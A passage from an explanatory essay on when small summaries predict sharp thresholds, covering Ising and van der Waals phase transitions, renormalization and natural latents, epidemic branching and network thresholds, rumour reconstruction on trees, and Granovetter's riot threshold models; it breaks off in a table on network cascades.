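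Approximation errors matter most near the critical value. Suppose a simple model of the election is never wrong by more than two votes. If it predicts 60 votes, the proposition will pass. If it predicts 51, the true count could be 49, and the proposition would fail. So a summary that is accurate on average may still not be enough to predict whether a system near its threshold will cross it.

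## Phase changes: sharp transitions in systems with few summary variables

A summary can be small and causally valid without having a threshold. The pressure of an ideal gas in a rigid, sealed box is p = NT/V, where N is the number of molecules, T is the temperature in energy units and V is the volume. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the pressure, and each degree adds the same amount. The physicist Leo Kadanoff points out in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) that this law allows no phase transition, an abrupt change such as boiling or melting.

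The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules. In 1873, Johannes van der Waals made two corrections. Molecules take up room, so each has less than the full volume to move in. They also attract each other, so those approaching a wall are pulled back and hit it less hard:

p = NT/(V − Nb) − a(N/V)²

Here b is the room each molecule takes up, and a is the strength of the attraction. The equation has the same variables as before, plus two constants for each fluid, but it predicts that a cool enough fluid can separate into a dense liquid and a thin vapour. Interactions between the molecules create this abrupt change.

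### How interactions produce a threshold

The Ising model is a simplified magnet that shows how this happens. Each point on a grid has a spin, a tiny magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, but heat disturbs them. The coupling J is the strength of the tendency to align divided by the temperature, so cooling the magnet raises J. An outside magnetic field, h, favours one direction.

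The usual first approximation, mean-field theory, takes three steps:

1. A single spin in a field h points up with probability proportional to eʰ and down with probability proportional to e⁻ʰ. Its average value is therefore (eʰ − e⁻ʰ)/(eʰ + e⁻ʰ), which is tanh h.
2. A spin with z neighbours also feels a pull of J from each of them. Mean-field theory replaces every neighbour by its average value, m, so the total field is h + zJm.
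3. All the spins are alike, so the average value of this spin must also be m. Writing K for zJ gives m = tanh(Km + h).

Without an outside field, the condition is m = tanh(Km). One solution is always m = 0, where equal numbers of spins point each way, and at K = 0.9 it's the only one. If we put a guess of m = 0.5 into the right-hand side, we get 0.42. Repeating the step gives 0.36, then 0.32, and the values keep falling towards zero.

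At K = 1.1, there are two more solutions, m = 0.50 and m = −0.50, where about three quarters of the spins point the same way. A guess of 0.01 now climbs to 0.50. The solution m = 0 still exists, but Kadanoff explains that it has a higher free energy, which a system at equilibrium minimises, so the magnet doesn't stay there.

The change comes at K = 1 because tanh x is almost equal to x when x is small. A slight majority m among a spin's neighbours therefore gives that spin an average value of about Km. Each round of influence shrinks the majority if K is below 1, whereas if K is above 1 the majority grows until the tanh curve flattens out.

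| K | Size of m | Share of spins in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 59% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |

The magnetisation, m, rises very steeply just above K = 1 but doesn't jump there. Physicists call this a continuous transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a quantity does jump.

### Why the pattern of contacts matters

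Mean-field theory ignores fluctuations in a spin's neighbours, which can make its predictions badly wrong. For example, it predicts that spins along a line will align once K passes 1, but they never align above absolute zero. Heat always breaks the chain of aligned neighbours somewhere, and a single break cuts the connection, whereas on a two-dimensional grid influence can go around it.

The critical value of K therefore depends on how the spins are connected. It is about 1.76 on a square grid, from Lars Onsager's exact solution, and about 1.33 on a cubic one, from computer simulations. At K = 1.5, the cubic magnet is ordered and the square one isn't, even though the neighbours' total influence on each spin is the same in both. Kadanoff's later paper, *Theories of Matter* (2010), notes that mean-field theory works well when forces reach far enough for many particles to act directly on each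 one. So a threshold of exactly 1 is most plausible where each part of a system has many direct contacts.

### Universality

Mean-field theory also gets the behaviour near the transition wrong. As a fluid warms towards its critical temperature, T_c, the density difference between its liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β. Mean-field theory gives β = 1/2, but in 1945 E. A. Guggenheim found that β = 1/3 fitted data from seven fluids. The exact value for the two-dimensional Ising model is 1/8.

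Seven fluids with different molecules share an exponent, which is surprising. The renormalization group, a method for working out how a system looks at larger and larger scales, explains why. Kadanoff illustrates it with a grid of 81 spins divided into nine blocks of nine. One new spin replaces each block and points the way most of the spins in that block did. The physicist then looks for couplings between the new spins that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones, and repeats the process.

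Around 1970, Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a full theory by including every kind of coupling the system could have. Near the critical point, each round multiplies a suitable combination of couplings, s, by a fixed factor:

s′ = ℓ^y · s

Here ℓ is the factor by which the scale increases in each round, which is 3 for blocks of nine spins on a square grid. If y is positive, the coupling grows with scale and is called relevant. If y is negative, it shrinks and is called irrelevant. With ℓ = 3 and y = −1, ten rounds divide the coupling by 59,049.

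The distance from the critical temperature is relevant, with y = 1 in the two-dimensional Ising model, so it triples in each round. A magnet that starts 0.01% away from the critical temperature is no longer close to it after about eight rounds. A tiny difference in the original coupling between spins can therefore produce very different magnets. If that coupling was slightly below its critical value, the coupling between blocks falls towards zero and distant blocks become independent, but if it was slightly above, the coupling between blocks grows without limit and they all align.

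Most microscopic details are irrelevant in this sense, so systems that differ only in those details behave the same way near the transition. That behavior depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordering, such as whether spins can point in only two directions or anywhere in a plane. Systems that share these features form a universality class. One class includes boiling fluids near their critical points and magnets with a single preferred axis.

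The critical temperature isn't universal. It is 31°C for carbon dioxide and about 374°C for water, even though both have the same exponents. The details that fade at large scales still help set the transition temperature. Universality therefore supports a claim about the form of a transition, but it doesn't meet the requirement that a clean threshold carry over without refitting.

Rescaling can sometimes help. If you divide a fluid's temperature, pressure and density by their critical values, van der Waals's equation becomes the same for every fluid. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this to predict helium's low-temperature behaviour from measurements at higher temperatures and pressures, accurately enough to design the equipment that first liquefied it. Like the sled's friction coefficient, the critical values were useful because he could estimate them before liquefying helium.

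### Why large-scale summaries can be small

Renormalization also gives a reason to expect information at a distance to be low-dimensional, which the telephone theorem does not. Each relevant coupling corresponds to a quantity that matters at large scales, as the external field corresponds to the magnetisation. A system with few relevant couplings therefore has few such quantities.

Several papers explicitly link renormalization to information theory. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) builds on the idea of summarising a block by whatever has the most mutual information with its surroundings. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) proves that, in systems described by a field theory, the best compressed summaries of this kind identify the same quantities as renormalization. *Statistical physics through the lens of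 real-space mutual information* (2021) presents an algorithm that learns these quantities from examples of a system's detailed state, without repeated coarse-graining.

This is some of the best theoretical support for abstractability, because it derives small summaries instead of assuming them. But it applies to physical systems with a known mathematical form, and nobody has shown that rumours or markets belong to that class. Someone also has to choose what the summary should be informative about. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts this choice with most versions of renormalization, which need a rule, set in advance, for which details to remove first.

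### Why real transitions are slightly rounded

A perfectly sharp transition needs an infinite system. The properties of an Ising magnet come from a sum with one smooth term for each arrangement of the spins. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a finite magnet can change very quickly but never abruptly. This wasn't obvious at first. At a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam, physicists disagreed about whether statistical mechanics could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

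The rounding shrinks as the system grows. Well below the critical temperature, 100 spins act almost like one large spin, with an average value of about tanh(100h). As the field h rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the average goes from −0.76 to 0.76. With 10²⁰ spins, the same change happens as the field rises from −10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, which no instrument could distinguish from a jump.

Transitions in temperature are rounded too. The correlation length, the distance over which you can still infer much about one spin's direction from another's, grows as the magnet approaches the critical temperature. The rounding begins when this length reaches the size of the magnet. In two dimensions, the rounded range is roughly 10% of the critical temperature for a grid of 10 by 10 spins and 0.1% for one of 1,000 by 1,000. If groups of people or firms behaved similarly, a system of thirty banks would change steeply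 over a range of values instead of at a precise critical value.

### A change in which variables are natural latents

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes the Ising transition in terms of latents. When the coupling is weak, distant chunks of the magnet are almost independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. Wentworth and Lorell call this an empty latent. When the coupling is strong, most spins point in a consensus direction. This direction is a natural latent because an observer can work it out from any large enough chunk, and distant chunks are independent once it is known.

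The transition therefore changes which variables are natural latents, as well as their values. Wentworth and Lorell treat the change in variables as the "defining feature" of a phase change. In their other example, a gas cools until it becomes solid. They expect the solid's position, orientation and shape to replace temperature and pressure as the natural latent. Temperature arguably remains part of the natural latent, though, since a solid at equilibrium has the same temperature throughout.

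Boiling is harder to fit into this definition. Temperature and density summarise both water and steam, and boiling changes the density but not which variables matter. The same is true of a magnet whose consensus direction flips from up to down. A change of natural latents seems to identify one important kind of phase change, but it doesn't cover all of them.

Where the definition does apply, someone who watches for a transition by monitoring only the present natural latents may not be measuring the variable that will matter most after the change. While the coupling is weak, the consensus direction doesn't exist yet, so an observer has no reason to track it.

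### Why the summary is least reliable at the threshold

A reader commenting on the post suggested that the usual abstractions break down at critical points. The mean-field figures illustrate this as K falls towards 1. Suppose an observer estimates the consensus direction from the majority in a chunk of 100 spins, which are independent given the consensus. At K = 1.1, the chance of getting the direction wrong is less than one in a million. At K = 1.01, the consensus is so weak that the chance is about 4%.

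Real magnets are harder to summarize because neighbouring spins fluctuate together. In the two-dimensional model, the correlation length doubles each time the gap to the critical temperature halves, so chunks that were far enough apart to be independent become correlated as the transition approaches. At the critical point of an infinite magnet, chunks are correlated however far apart they are. Fluids similarly turn milky near their critical points because patches of higher and lower density grow large enough to scatter light.

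Distant regions still don't influence each other directly. In any classical system at equilibrium with local interactions, whatever lies between two regions accounts for all the correlation between them, even at a critical point, as Chen (2026) explains in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 spins, for example, the middle column separates the left side from the right. An observer who knows all 1,000 spins in that column learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. So a mediator always exists, but at the critical point one or two numbers may no longer be enough to summarize it.

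Chen adds that a process away from equilibrium need not have this property. For example, two distant villages may share a dialect word because settlers from the same town founded both, even though nobody living between them uses it. Much of what spreads between people probably works like this, so even the guarantee that holds for magnets may not apply to it.

These results suggest that the natural abstraction hypothesis can support a threshold between two regimes, each with its own reliable summary, but that the summaries are least reliable at the threshold. This is an inference from the physics, and Wentworth and Lorell don't make the argument in these terms. An observer could be confident that a system at K = 0.5 is disordered and one at K = 3 is ordered, but still be unable to say when a system approaching the critical value will change. Universality partly compensates for this, because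 the statistical pattern of the fluctuations is most alike across materials at the threshold, where a small summary of any one system fails.

### When history matters

In an ordered magnet, K and the outside field don't always settle which way the spins point. The direction can also depend on where they pointed before. A simple equation shows why:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as its magnetisation in suitable units, and h is an outside push. The term x reinforces whichever direction the system already favours, and −x³ stops x from growing without limit. Kadanoff describes how Lev Landau obtained a cubic equation of this kind for many phase transitions near their critical points.

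The system is at rest when h = x³ − x. The curve x³ − x turns where 3x² = 1, at x = ±0.577, and its values there are ∓0.385. If h lies between −0.385 and 0.385, there are three rest states. The outer two are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance, but it moves away from the middle one.

| h | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | none |
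| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

Suppose h starts at −0.5 and rises slowly. The system follows the lower state, which reaches −0.58 when h is 0.385. That state then disappears, and x jumps to 1.15. Reducing h to 0.3 won't reverse the jump, since the upper state is still stable there. The system returns to the lower state only when h falls below −0.385.

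This system has only two variables and changes abruptly, but it has no single critical value of h. Someone who knows only that h is 0.3 can't tell whether x is −0.79 or 1.13. Even if h stays at 0.3, a temporary shock that pushes x from −0.79 to above −0.34 is enough to move the system to the state at 1.13. A policy that keeps h below 0.385 would therefore not prevent the jump if shocks are large, and returning h to its old level afterwards might not undo it.

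The size of the system also matters. Kadanoff notes that a small magnet will eventually pass through all its possible arrangements, while a large one tends to get stuck with its spins mostly up or mostly down. Similarly, random fluctuations in a small group could carry x past the unstable state without any outside shock, so the group's history would eventually stop mattering.

Whether x jumps depends on how strongly the system reinforces itself, which r measures in the more general equation dx/dt = h + rx − x³. When r is positive, the jumps occur at h = ±2(r/3)^(3/2), so halving r from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to ±0.136. When r is zero or negative, each h has only one rest state, and x changes smoothly. Similarly, liquid water can become vapour without boiling if someone raises the pressure above about 218 atmospheres, heats the water past 374°C, lowers the pressure and then lets it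 cool to 150°C at ordinary pressure.

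## Spreading processes: when one number decides between dying out and growing

Epidemics are the best example of a simple threshold. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes directly. An outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1, and this threshold is the same for measles, influenza and chain letters. Mathematicians derive the threshold from a branching process, a model in which each case causes a random number of new cases, independently of all the others. The same model describes how surnames survive and how neutrons multiply in a reactor.

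### Why the critical value is 1

One case leads to an average of R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and Rⁿ in round n. If R is 0.9, the average in round 50 is about 0.005. The probability of any cases can't exceed the average number of cases, so the chance that the outbreak is over by then is at least about 99.5%. If R is 1.5, the average in round 50 is over 600 million.

A large average doesn't mean that most outbreaks grow, because a few enormous ones could account for it. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one case eventually dies out. If the first case infects j people, all j of their chains have to die out, which has probability qʲ. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

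q = Σ pⱼ qʲ

where pⱼ is the probability that a case infects exactly j people. If each case has many contacts and a small, equal chance of infecting each one, j follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes q = e^(−R(1−q)).

Putting q = 0 into the right-hand side gives the probability that the outbreak ends with the first case. Putting that result back in gives the probability that it ends within two rounds, and so on. For R = 1.5, the first three probabilities are 22%, 31% and 36%, and later ones level off at 42%. For R = 0.9, the first three are 41%, 59% and 69%, and later ones keep rising towards 100%.

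The probability of survival, s = 1 − q, satisfies s = 1 − e^(−Rs). When s is small, the right-hand side is slightly less than Rs. If R is 1 or less, the two sides are equal only at s = 0, so the outbreak is certain to die out. If R is above 1, they are also equal at a positive value of s. The mean-field magnet has a critical value of K = 1 for the same reason, and the change is continuous in both cases. For the outbreak, the probability of survival is 2% at R = 1.01, 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5.

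The model assumes an unlimited supply of people to infect. In a real town, R falls as people become immune. If it starts at 1.5 and people mix at random, it drops below 1 once more than a third of them are immune, and the outbreak starts to shrink. The model also assumes that each exposure acts independently of the others, which isn't true of behaviour that people adopt only after seeing several others adopt it.

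The critical value is the same across diseases and towns, but R varies. Like the sled's ratio of slope to friction, R is useful only to someone who can measure it independently. Suppose an infected person meets ten people a day for five days and has a 3% chance of infecting each of them. R is then 1.5, which a doctor could calculate before the outbreak begins.

### Variation between spreaders

Two diseases with the same R can behave very differently. Epidemiologists often describe the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean of R and a dispersion parameter, k. A smaller k means that fewer cases cause more of the spread. The probability of dying out then satisfies

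q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The table shows the results for R = 1.5.

| Distribution of new cases | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that an outbreak from one case dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 42% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 40% | 67% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.27 | 60% | 85% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 76% | 93% |

The threshold stays at R = 1 in every row, but R alone no longer gives a useful forecast for a single case. Forecasts improve as cases accumulate. If ten infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that at least one starts a lasting outbreak is over 99.9% under the Poisson distribution but about 50% when k is 0.1.

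In real diseases, the number of people each case infects does vary this much. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues warned in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) that R can obscure large differences between individuals, which superspreading events during the SARS epidemic had made obvious. For early COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread.

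A later meta-analysis, *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, collected 9,591 cases from 259 studies and estimated k at 0.27. About 67% of these people infected nobody, while 287 infected more than five people each. Under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, only about three people would have infected that many.

The mean in these data was 0.88, which would imply that the pandemic was dying out, though for much of that period it plainly wasn't. Contact tracers probably missed some infections, and people who knew they were infected may have stayed at home. So even with thousands of cases, a direct count can give an R below 1 when the true value is above it.

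Variation in how many people each case infects also makes R harder to estimate from a sample. To distinguish an R of 1.5 from 1 with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need to trace about 24 cases if those numbers follow a Poisson distribution, but about 380 if k is 0.1. In natural-latent terms, R is less redundant when a few people do most of the spreading, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

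### Contact networks and eigenvalues

A single R also ignores who meets whom. Networks can be described with a contact matrix, which has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where two people are in contact and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose an infected person infects each contact at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which they can catch the infection again. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for "susceptible, infected, susceptible". While infections are rare, the probability pᵢ that person i is infected changes at the rate

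dpᵢ/dt = β · (sum of pⱼ over i's contacts) − δ · pᵢ

For certain patterns of infection probabilities, the sum of the probabilities of a person's contacts is the same multiple of that person's own probability for everyone. The largest such multiple is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix. The pattern with this multiple grows without changing shape if βλ is greater than δ, where β is the infection rate per contact and δ is the recovery rate. The threshold for β/δ is therefore 1/λ. This is a mean-field result because it treats the infections of neighbouring people as independent.

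In a ring of 101 people, everyone has two contacts. If everyone has the same probability of infection, the probabilities of each person's contacts add up to twice that person's own, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. A star with one hub and 100 leaves also has 101 people, with an average of 1.98 contacts. Suppose the hub's probability is 10 units and each leaf's is 1. The probabilities of the hub's contacts add up to 100, and each leaf's only contact is the hub, at 10. Both totals are ten times the person's own probability, so λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1.

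An infection with a ratio of 0.2 should therefore die out on the ring but persist on the star, where the hub and its leaves keep reinfecting each other. The best response also differs, because vaccinating the hub reduces λ from 10 to 0, while vaccinating one person on the ring reduces it only from 2 to 1.999.

Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, extended this result to a wide range of diseases, including those with incubation periods and those that leave people immune. They define an effective strength

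s = λ · C

where C depends on the disease but not on the network, and the tipping point is s = 1. In the simplest models, C is β/δ. If healthy people get vaccinated at rate θ and lose their protection at rate γ, it becomes (β/δ) · γ/(γ + θ). When the two rates are equal, half the healthy population is protected at any time, and s is half as large. The length of the incubation period makes no difference to the threshold.

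To test this, they simulated four of the models on a map of internet routing with 3,995 nodes and 15,420 links. In each model, large outbreaks began at s = 1. A network of that size has almost 8 million pairs of nodes that could be linked, yet the single number s summarised whether a large outbreak could occur.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a small outbreak dies out when s is below 1, and its proof assumes that neighbours are independent. An outbreak can still die out when s is above 1. Suppose people on a very long ring become immune after one infection, and β equals δ. Then s is 2, but an infected person has only an even chance of infecting each neighbour before recovering. The infection spreads to an average of one person on each side, so the outbreak ends after about three cases on average.

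Allowing reinfection doesn't remove the error. In simulations on a very long ring, the SIS threshold is about 1.65, more than three times the mean-field value of 0.5. One of an infected person's two neighbours is usually the one who infected them. That neighbour is often still infected, so the person has fewer chances to spread the infection than the mean-field approximation assumes.

### Networks whose threshold vanishes

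A few people with very many contacts can greatly lower the threshold. In a town where 99% of people have two contacts and 1% have 100, the average is about three. But an infection travels along contacts, and the person at the end of a randomly chosen contact has about 35 contacts on average, because people with more contacts are more likely to be reached this way. If contacts are otherwise random, the mean-field threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the average number of contacts divided by the average of the squared number of contacts. For this town, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.34 if everyone had the average number.

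Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, applied this reasoning to computer viruses. They studied records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that the surviving strains typically lasted for months while infecting a tiny share of computers. Under an ordinary threshold, this would require every surviving strain to have a spreading rate just above the critical value, an unlikely coincidence.

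Their explanation was that the internet is scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with k links falls only as a power of k. The average of k² can then grow without limit as the network grows, and the threshold falls to zero. In their model, each new node links to three existing ones and favours those that already have many links. The share of nodes infected in the long run is about

2e^(−1/(3τ))

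where τ is the spreading rate relative to the recovery rate. Simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes fitted this form.

Even with a threshold of zero, the formula gives very low infection rates when τ is small. The infected share is about 7% at τ = 0.1, 0.25% at 0.05 and one node in nine million at 0.02. In a network of a million computers, the last figure amounts to less than one infected computer, so the infection would in practice die out.

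The threshold also doesn't carry over exactly between networks that grew by the same rule but differ in size. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that any finite scale-free network has a positive threshold. Under the mean-field approximation, the threshold for this model is about 0.05 with a million nodes and 0.03 with a billion.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, that the usual threshold returns if the distribution of contacts has an exponential cutoff, which makes people with very many contacts extremely rare. Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for random trees in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*. The threshold is positive if and only if the number of branches has an exponential tail, meaning that the probability of k branches falls at least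 exponentially fast as k grows.

This condition is stricter than the mean-field one. If the share of people with k contacts falls as 1/k⁴, the average of k² is finite, so the mean-field formula gives a positive threshold. But this tail isn't exponential, so the true threshold is zero. A large enough hub can keep an infection going for a long time by passing it back and forth with its contacts, and the averages don't capture this.

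### When the eigenvalue describes only a corner of the network

The same hubs can make 1/λ misleading in a finite network. Suppose the star with 100 leaves is attached to a ring of a million people. The combined network has a λ of about 10, almost entirely because of the star. An infection with a ratio of 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.1, but it persists only around the hub and hardly spreads along the ring.

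Physicists call a pattern localized when it is concentrated on a few nodes. *Localization and Spreading of Diseases in Complex Networks* (2012) showed that when the pattern belonging to λ is localized, a disease with an infection rate just above 1/λ is mostly confined to a finite number of nodes. A large epidemic appears only at higher infection rates, after a smooth rise with no strict threshold. If the pattern covers the whole network, the large epidemic begins at 1/λ.

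Localization seems to be common. *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading* (Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, 2018) found that in most of the real networks it examined, the pattern was concentrated either on the largest hub and its contacts or on a densely connected core. This location strongly affected how well simple vaccination strategies worked. *Network localization is unalterable by infections in bursts* (Liu and Van Mieghem, 2018) showed that, just above the threshold, releasing infections in bursts doesn't turn localized spread into a network-wide epidemic.

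Many networks also have one-way links. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025) lists email viruses, information on social networks and infections between patients and health workers as cases that call for directed models. In an extreme case, posts pass from a celebrity to a million followers and never back. This network has no loops, so the eigenvalue λ is 0, yet one post can reach a million people. The eigenvalue therefore measures whether something can sustain itself, not how far it can reach.

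### Whether the original message survives

A rumour can spread to everyone while its original content disappears. Suppose it has two versions, everyone who hears it tells d new people, and each retelling switches the version with probability ε. The rumour grows whenever d is above 1, but this doesn't guarantee that someone who hears all the latest retellings can work out which version came first.

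Along a single noisy chain, the original version is eventually lost. With branching, each copy becomes less reliable, but the number of copies grows. After n rounds, there are dⁿ copies, and the original version leads the other by an average of dⁿ(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce leads of around d^(n/2) in either direction. The expected lead outgrows chance only if

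d(1 − 2ε)² > 1

For d = 2, this requires ε to be below about 0.146. The table shows what happens after 20 rounds, when there are about a million copies.

| ε | d(1 − 2ε)² | Average lead of the original version | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.62 | 127,000 | 71,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 38 | 1,500 |

The variation is larger in the first row because an early mistake affects a large share of the later copies. A listener can do better than guessing in this case, but for the same reason can never be certain, however many copies there are.

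*Survey*, Mossel's review of research on this problem, describes several proofs that no method works below the threshold. One shows that the copies together can't contain more information about the origin than the sum of what each contains separately. At ε = 0.2, each copy contains about a billionth of a bit after 20 rounds, so a million of them contain at most about 0.001 bits. *Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction* (2012) states that the information also disappears when d(1 − 2ε)² is exactly 1.

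At ε = 0.2, the original version survives only if d is above 2.78. If d is between 1 and 2.78, the rumour keeps growing, but someone who hears it late can't tell how it started. So even one simple process has different thresholds for whether the rumour spreads and whether its origin still matters.

A simple majority vote over all the final copies has the same threshold as the best possible method, but the vote has to count all the copies at once. Suppose d is 3 and an observer instead works backwards, guessing what each person said from the majority of their three listeners and keeping only that guess. This method fails once ε reaches 1/6, while a vote over all the copies works up to about 0.21. Reducing the evidence to one bit at every step loses information that the full set of copies contains.

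The same mathematics limits what anyone can learn from a network about its hidden groups. Suppose a large random network has two equal groups, and everyone has an average of three contacts in their own group and one in the other. This is exactly at the threshold, so no method can assign people to groups better than guessing. With averages of 3.5 and 0.5, some methods can do better than guessing. A latent variable can therefore affect the probability of every link in a network and still be impossible to recover from those links.

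### Why the formula fails for signals with more states

Suppose the rumour is about a name, with q possibilities. Each person passes on the name they heard with probability c and otherwise picks one of the q names at random. For two names, c equals 1 − 2ε, so the condition becomes dc² > 1. *Information flow on trees* shows that with more names, this remains the threshold for anyone who knows only how many of the final copies contain each name. But someone who also knows who heard the rumour from whom can sometimes infer something about the original name even below this threshold.

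If there are ten thousand possible names and two people who heard the rumour from the same person both say "Kowalczyk", that person almost certainly said it too, because the two are very unlikely to have made the same mistake. An observer can use such matches, which the totals don't show, to work backwards through the tree. With enough possible names, this works when dc > 1. For example, with d = 3 and c = 0.5, dc² is only 0.75, but dc is 1.5.

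In *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022) worked out much of what happens between these extremes. The formula is exact for two states, and they proved that it is also exact for three or four if d is large enough. It fails for five or more because the origin remains detectable slightly below the predicted threshold. With four states and retellings that tend to change the message, it fails on regular trees if d is 24 or less.

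Physicists conjectured in 2011 that when a network has five or more hidden groups, the groups can sometimes be detected in principle below the threshold, but not by any efficient method. If so, detecting the groups at all and detecting them efficiently have different thresholds.

The formula can also fail when the information lies only in combinations of copies. Mossel describes a signal based on secret sharing, which splits a message so that a few pieces reveal nothing. Under the formula, the origin would be lost however many branches there are, but an observer can still infer it if each person tells enough others. But if the observer's readings of the final copies are noisy enough, dc² = 1 is again the threshold for any number of states.

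## Social influence: tipping points among connected people and AI agents

The epidemic models treat exposures as independent, so if one exposure infects someone 10% of the time, two infect them 19% of the time. In social influence, the effect of an exposure can depend on how many came before it. For example, a worker may ignore the first two colleagues who go on strike and join when a third does.

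### One hundred people in a square

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person in a crowd by a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. People with low thresholds care little about arrest or gain a lot from rioting. Others wait until the crowd is large enough to make joining safe.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join because everyone else would need at least two people to be rioting already. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it shrinks the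 riot from 100 people to one.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a riot to spread to everyone in a group of 100: for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The riot stops at the first of these 100 conditions that fails. So even if every individual has a sharp threshold, the group has no tipping point that an observer could work out from the average threshold.

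Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, the riot settles at about 4 people, but if the standard deviation is 12.5, nearly everyone joins. Granovetter put the critical value at about 12.2, where the final number jumps from about 6 to nearly 100. This tipping point is sharp and involves only two numbers, but an observer who tracked only average opinion would miss it because it depends on how much people differ. The calculation also assumes that thresholds follow an exact bell curve, which real crowds are too small to do.

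Chance affects whether a crowd riots, even if the city's population never changes. Suppose 1% of residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so one person riots alone. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

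Friendships also affect whether people join a riot. Suppose people give friends twice the weight of strangers, and someone will join once half the crowd is rioting. If 48 of the 100 people are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. In Granovetter's simulations, friendships usually reduced the riot of 100 to a riot of one by breaking the chain of people joining. The riot of one was more stable and rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

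### How random behaviour can make crowds more predictable

In Granovetter's model, people always follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced each fixed threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as more people join. In their main version, someone with a threshold of 25% has a 12% chance of rioting when 15% of the crowd is rioting, a 27% chance at 20% and a 50% chance at 25%.

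They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. With the random version, all of them did within about 25 steps, because occasionally someone acts early by chance and fills a gap that would have stopped the riot. Crowds of 1,000 took about 10 steps, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable because they had larger gaps and fewer people to fill them.

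This weakens the objection that tiny details always decide the outcome. In a large enough crowd, the average and spread of thresholds may predict it well. But randomness also lets some crowds riot despite having too few instigators, which moves the boundary between success and failure. Anyone predicting the outcome would therefore also have to measure the amount of randomness. These results come from simulations, not real crowds.

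### Cascades through a network

People usually see what their own contacts do rather than what the whole crowd does. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses this to explain why small shocks occasionally cause very large cascades. In the model, a person adopts a behaviour once the share of their contacts who have adopted it reaches a threshold φ.

When only one person has adopted, the behaviour can spread only to people who need a single adopting contact. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) calls these people vulnerable. Someone with k contacts is vulnerable if their threshold φ is at most 1/k. A large cascade requires a connected cluster of vulnerable people that extends through the network.

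The condition follows from the same reasoning as the reproduction number. In a random network, a link leads to someone with k contacts with probability kpₖ/⟨k⟩, where pₖ is the share of people who have k contacts and ⟨k⟩ is the average number. If that person is vulnerable, they adopt and expose k − 1 others. A large cascade is possible if

Σ k(k − 1) pₖ ρₖ / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where ρₖ is the share of people with k contacts who are vulnerable. The table applies this to a random network in which everyone has a threshold of 18%, so that only people with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable.

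| Average number of contacts | New adopters per adopter at the start | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.73 | Yes |
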